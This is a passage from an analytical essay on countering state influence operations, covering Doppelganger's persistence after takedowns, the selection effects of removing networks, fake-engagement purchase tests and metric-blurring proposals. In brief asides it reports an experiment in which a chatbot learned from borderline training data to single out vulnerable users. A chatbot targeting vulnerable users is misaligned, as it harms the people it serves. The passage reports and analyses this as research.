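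But the campaign was still running despite American and European sanctions and the seizure of its domains in 2024. Its operators had registered new domains imitating news sites 17 months before they used them.

Meta saw Doppelganger stop suddenly on its platforms in late January 2026, then return in March with advertisements aimed at Hungary's election. By late May it was back to its usual targets, France and Germany. Meanwhile, the organizations behind it had set up smaller campaigns with more varied methods, aimed at Armenia, Moldova and the United States. "Disruption displaces threats; it rarely eliminates them," Meta concludes, and it sees the same pattern in scams, spyware and terrorist networks. Meta attributes the change to years of pressure from defenders. That is plausible, though an outsider can't rule out that a new budget or new instructions from Moscow caused it.

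Removing networks can also select for the ones that are hard to find. Suppose 80 of 100 networks are easy to find and 20 are hard. Each year platforms remove 60 percent of the easy ones and 10 percent of the hard ones, and new operators replace them by copying the survivors' methods.

| Year | Hard-to-find networks at the start | Networks removed during the year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 50 |
| 2 | 36 | 42 |
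| 3 | 56 | 32 |
| 4 | 74 | 23 |

There are still 100 networks at the start of every year even though removals fall by more than half, so the fall isn't a sign of success. Something similar happened when Williams and colleagues screened bad conversations out of their training data and the chatbot learned from the borderline ones that were left.

The example leaves out that an operator who keeps a campaign small to avoid attention also gives up most of its audience. Meta argues that constant pressure makes campaigns worse and limits their reach. About 1,300 accounts followed the Pages of one of the new campaigns linked to the Social Design Agency. But a campaign can adapt and still have a large audience. A network run from France and Spain, probably for Russian clients, changed its approach to get around Meta's rules on political advertising, and about 184,000 accounts followed its Facebook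 Pages.

How a platform removes accounts may also affect what an operator learns. Meta's *Security* page says the company takes down each network as a whole, which makes it harder for the people behind it to return. Removing accounts one at a time would also show the operator which behavior led to each removal. The Russian hackers in Anthropic's report used this kind of information to rebuild their malware.

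Accounts are cheap to replace. NATO StratCom COE found that a fake X account cost about 1.3 euro cents in 2025. Meta removed about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts from Pakistan, apparently created in bulk for later use. Removal does the most damage to operations that have an audience, because an audience is much harder to replace than an account.

Schroeder and colleagues want to make accounts harder and more expensive to create through stronger proof of identity and symbolic subscription fees. A one-euro fee would raise the cost of a thousand accounts from 13 euros to more than 1,000, while an ordinary user would pay one euro. A government could still afford it, since some of the Russian networks in Meta's report had spent more than 20,000 dollars on advertising. Proof of identity has more serious drawbacks. Millions of people have no identity documents, and dissidents may be in danger if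 a platform knows who they are. Schroeder and colleagues therefore suggest letting people verify themselves and still post anonymously.

They also recommend continuous monitoring for suspicious coordination, with public audits, but admit that genuine grassroots movements can look coordinated too. Audits would help outsiders judge whether a platform is silencing real people and whether the networks it removes come back.

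At present outsiders often can't tell. Nitzberg (2026), in *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging*, reports that X "uncovered" the 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts it announced in August 2026. DiResta calls this X's first public takedown in years and notes that X said it suspends accounts that break its authenticity rules. Neither says how many accounts X removed. Twitter used to share data from such networks with researchers. The Stanford Internet Observatory, where DiResta worked, published more than 70 analyses of takedowns and influence operations between 2019 and 2024. Only the platform can see technical evidence such as login patterns, but outsiders can follow a network across platforms.

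### Giving operators worse numbers

Platforms could also hide engagement counts, delay them or make them less exact. Laboratories could similarly limit the information a chatbot has about its users. In Williams and colleagues' experiment, a chatbot could single out vulnerable users because it had descriptions of them. Withholding those descriptions would have made this harder, but withholding such information would also make a chatbot less helpful to people who want it to remember them.

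Blurring the counts would most harm small, honest publishers. Suppose a platform randomly changes each post's count by about 20 percent. A bakery that compares four posts in each of two styles would find its averages off by about 10 percent. A network that compares 400 posts in each style would be off by only about 1 percent, because random errors largely cancel out over many posts.

Hiding the counts from everyone would also hide them from researchers, who use them to judge whether anyone noticed a campaign. Schroeder and colleagues propose access for approved researchers that protects users' privacy, and that access could continue even if a platform showed the public less.

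Fake engagement already makes the counts unreliable, including for people who buy it. Between September and November 2025, researchers working for NATO StratCom COE bought reactions from ten sellers for 126 nonpolitical posts. They identified about 30,000 fake accounts that supplied the reactions, then checked how much the platforms removed.

| Platform | Fake accounts removed within five weeks | Fake engagement still visible after four weeks |
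|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 96% | 70% |
| X | 82% | 43% |
| YouTube | 55% | 56% |
| Bluesky | 55% | 100% |
| Facebook | 39% | 79% |
| Instagram | 22% | 84% |
| TikTok | 4% | 68% or 83% (NATO StratCom COE gives both) |

On average, platforms removed half of the accounts, up from 13 percent in 2024. But removing an account doesn't necessarily correct the engagement count. VKontakte, a Russian social network, deleted nearly all of the accounts but left most of their reactions in place. When the researchers reported a sample of fake accounts, no platform removed more than a quarter of them. TikTok removed fake activity from the posts the researchers reported but left similar activity on the others.

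A buyer can't reliably find out how real people reacted by subtracting the purchased reactions, because sellers don't deliver exactly what they promise. In a separate test with advertisements, Instagram posts received 340 percent of the fake comments the researchers had paid for, while posts on X received about 25 percent. At those rates, someone who ordered 100 comments on Instagram and subtracted 100 from the total would mistake about 240 fake comments for real ones, and the same subtraction on X could produce a negative number.

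### Whose measure should improve?

If hindsight or an AI critic makes a laboratory's ratings more accurate, the laboratory gets a better model and users get better answers. But a defender against an influence operation may be better off if the operator keeps optimizing the wrong thing.

If a platform deleted the fake views in the earlier example of the two teams, the head office could see its mistake and move its money back. Schroeder and colleagues propose publishing audited figures on automated traffic, which might help an operator in the same way. Leaving fake engagement alone would keep the operator misinformed, but it would also mislead advertisers and readers who take popularity as a sign of what others think.

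Schroeder and colleagues also suggest discounting fake engagement when ranking posts. If a platform did this without correcting the visible totals, operators would pay for likes that gained them no reach, but readers would still see the inflated numbers. Ranking by agreement avoids more of this conflict, because an operator who learned to succeed under it would have to write posts that both parties like, and such posts are poorly suited to dividing a country.

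Public reports about campaigns raise the same difficulty. If Rid is right, alarming reports helped the Social Design Agency impress its funders. Reports that stress how few people saw a campaign keep the public from overestimating it, but they also give the funders a more honest assessment than their contractor does.

Some operators are trying to measure opinion themselves. Meta removed a campaign coordinated by a Russian public relations firm and ANO Dialog, an organization founded by Moscow's city government. In the United States, the campaign promoted favorable coverage of Kirill Dmitriev, a representative of Russia's president, and also distributed surveys asking whether Americans viewed him positively. Such a survey measures something much closer to the campaign's goal than a count of likes does. But the campaign's surveys often used leading questions, and the operators advertised the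 results as if they were trustworthy statistics. If the questions about Dmitriev were also leading, the operators would have learned little from the answers about what Americans thought of him.
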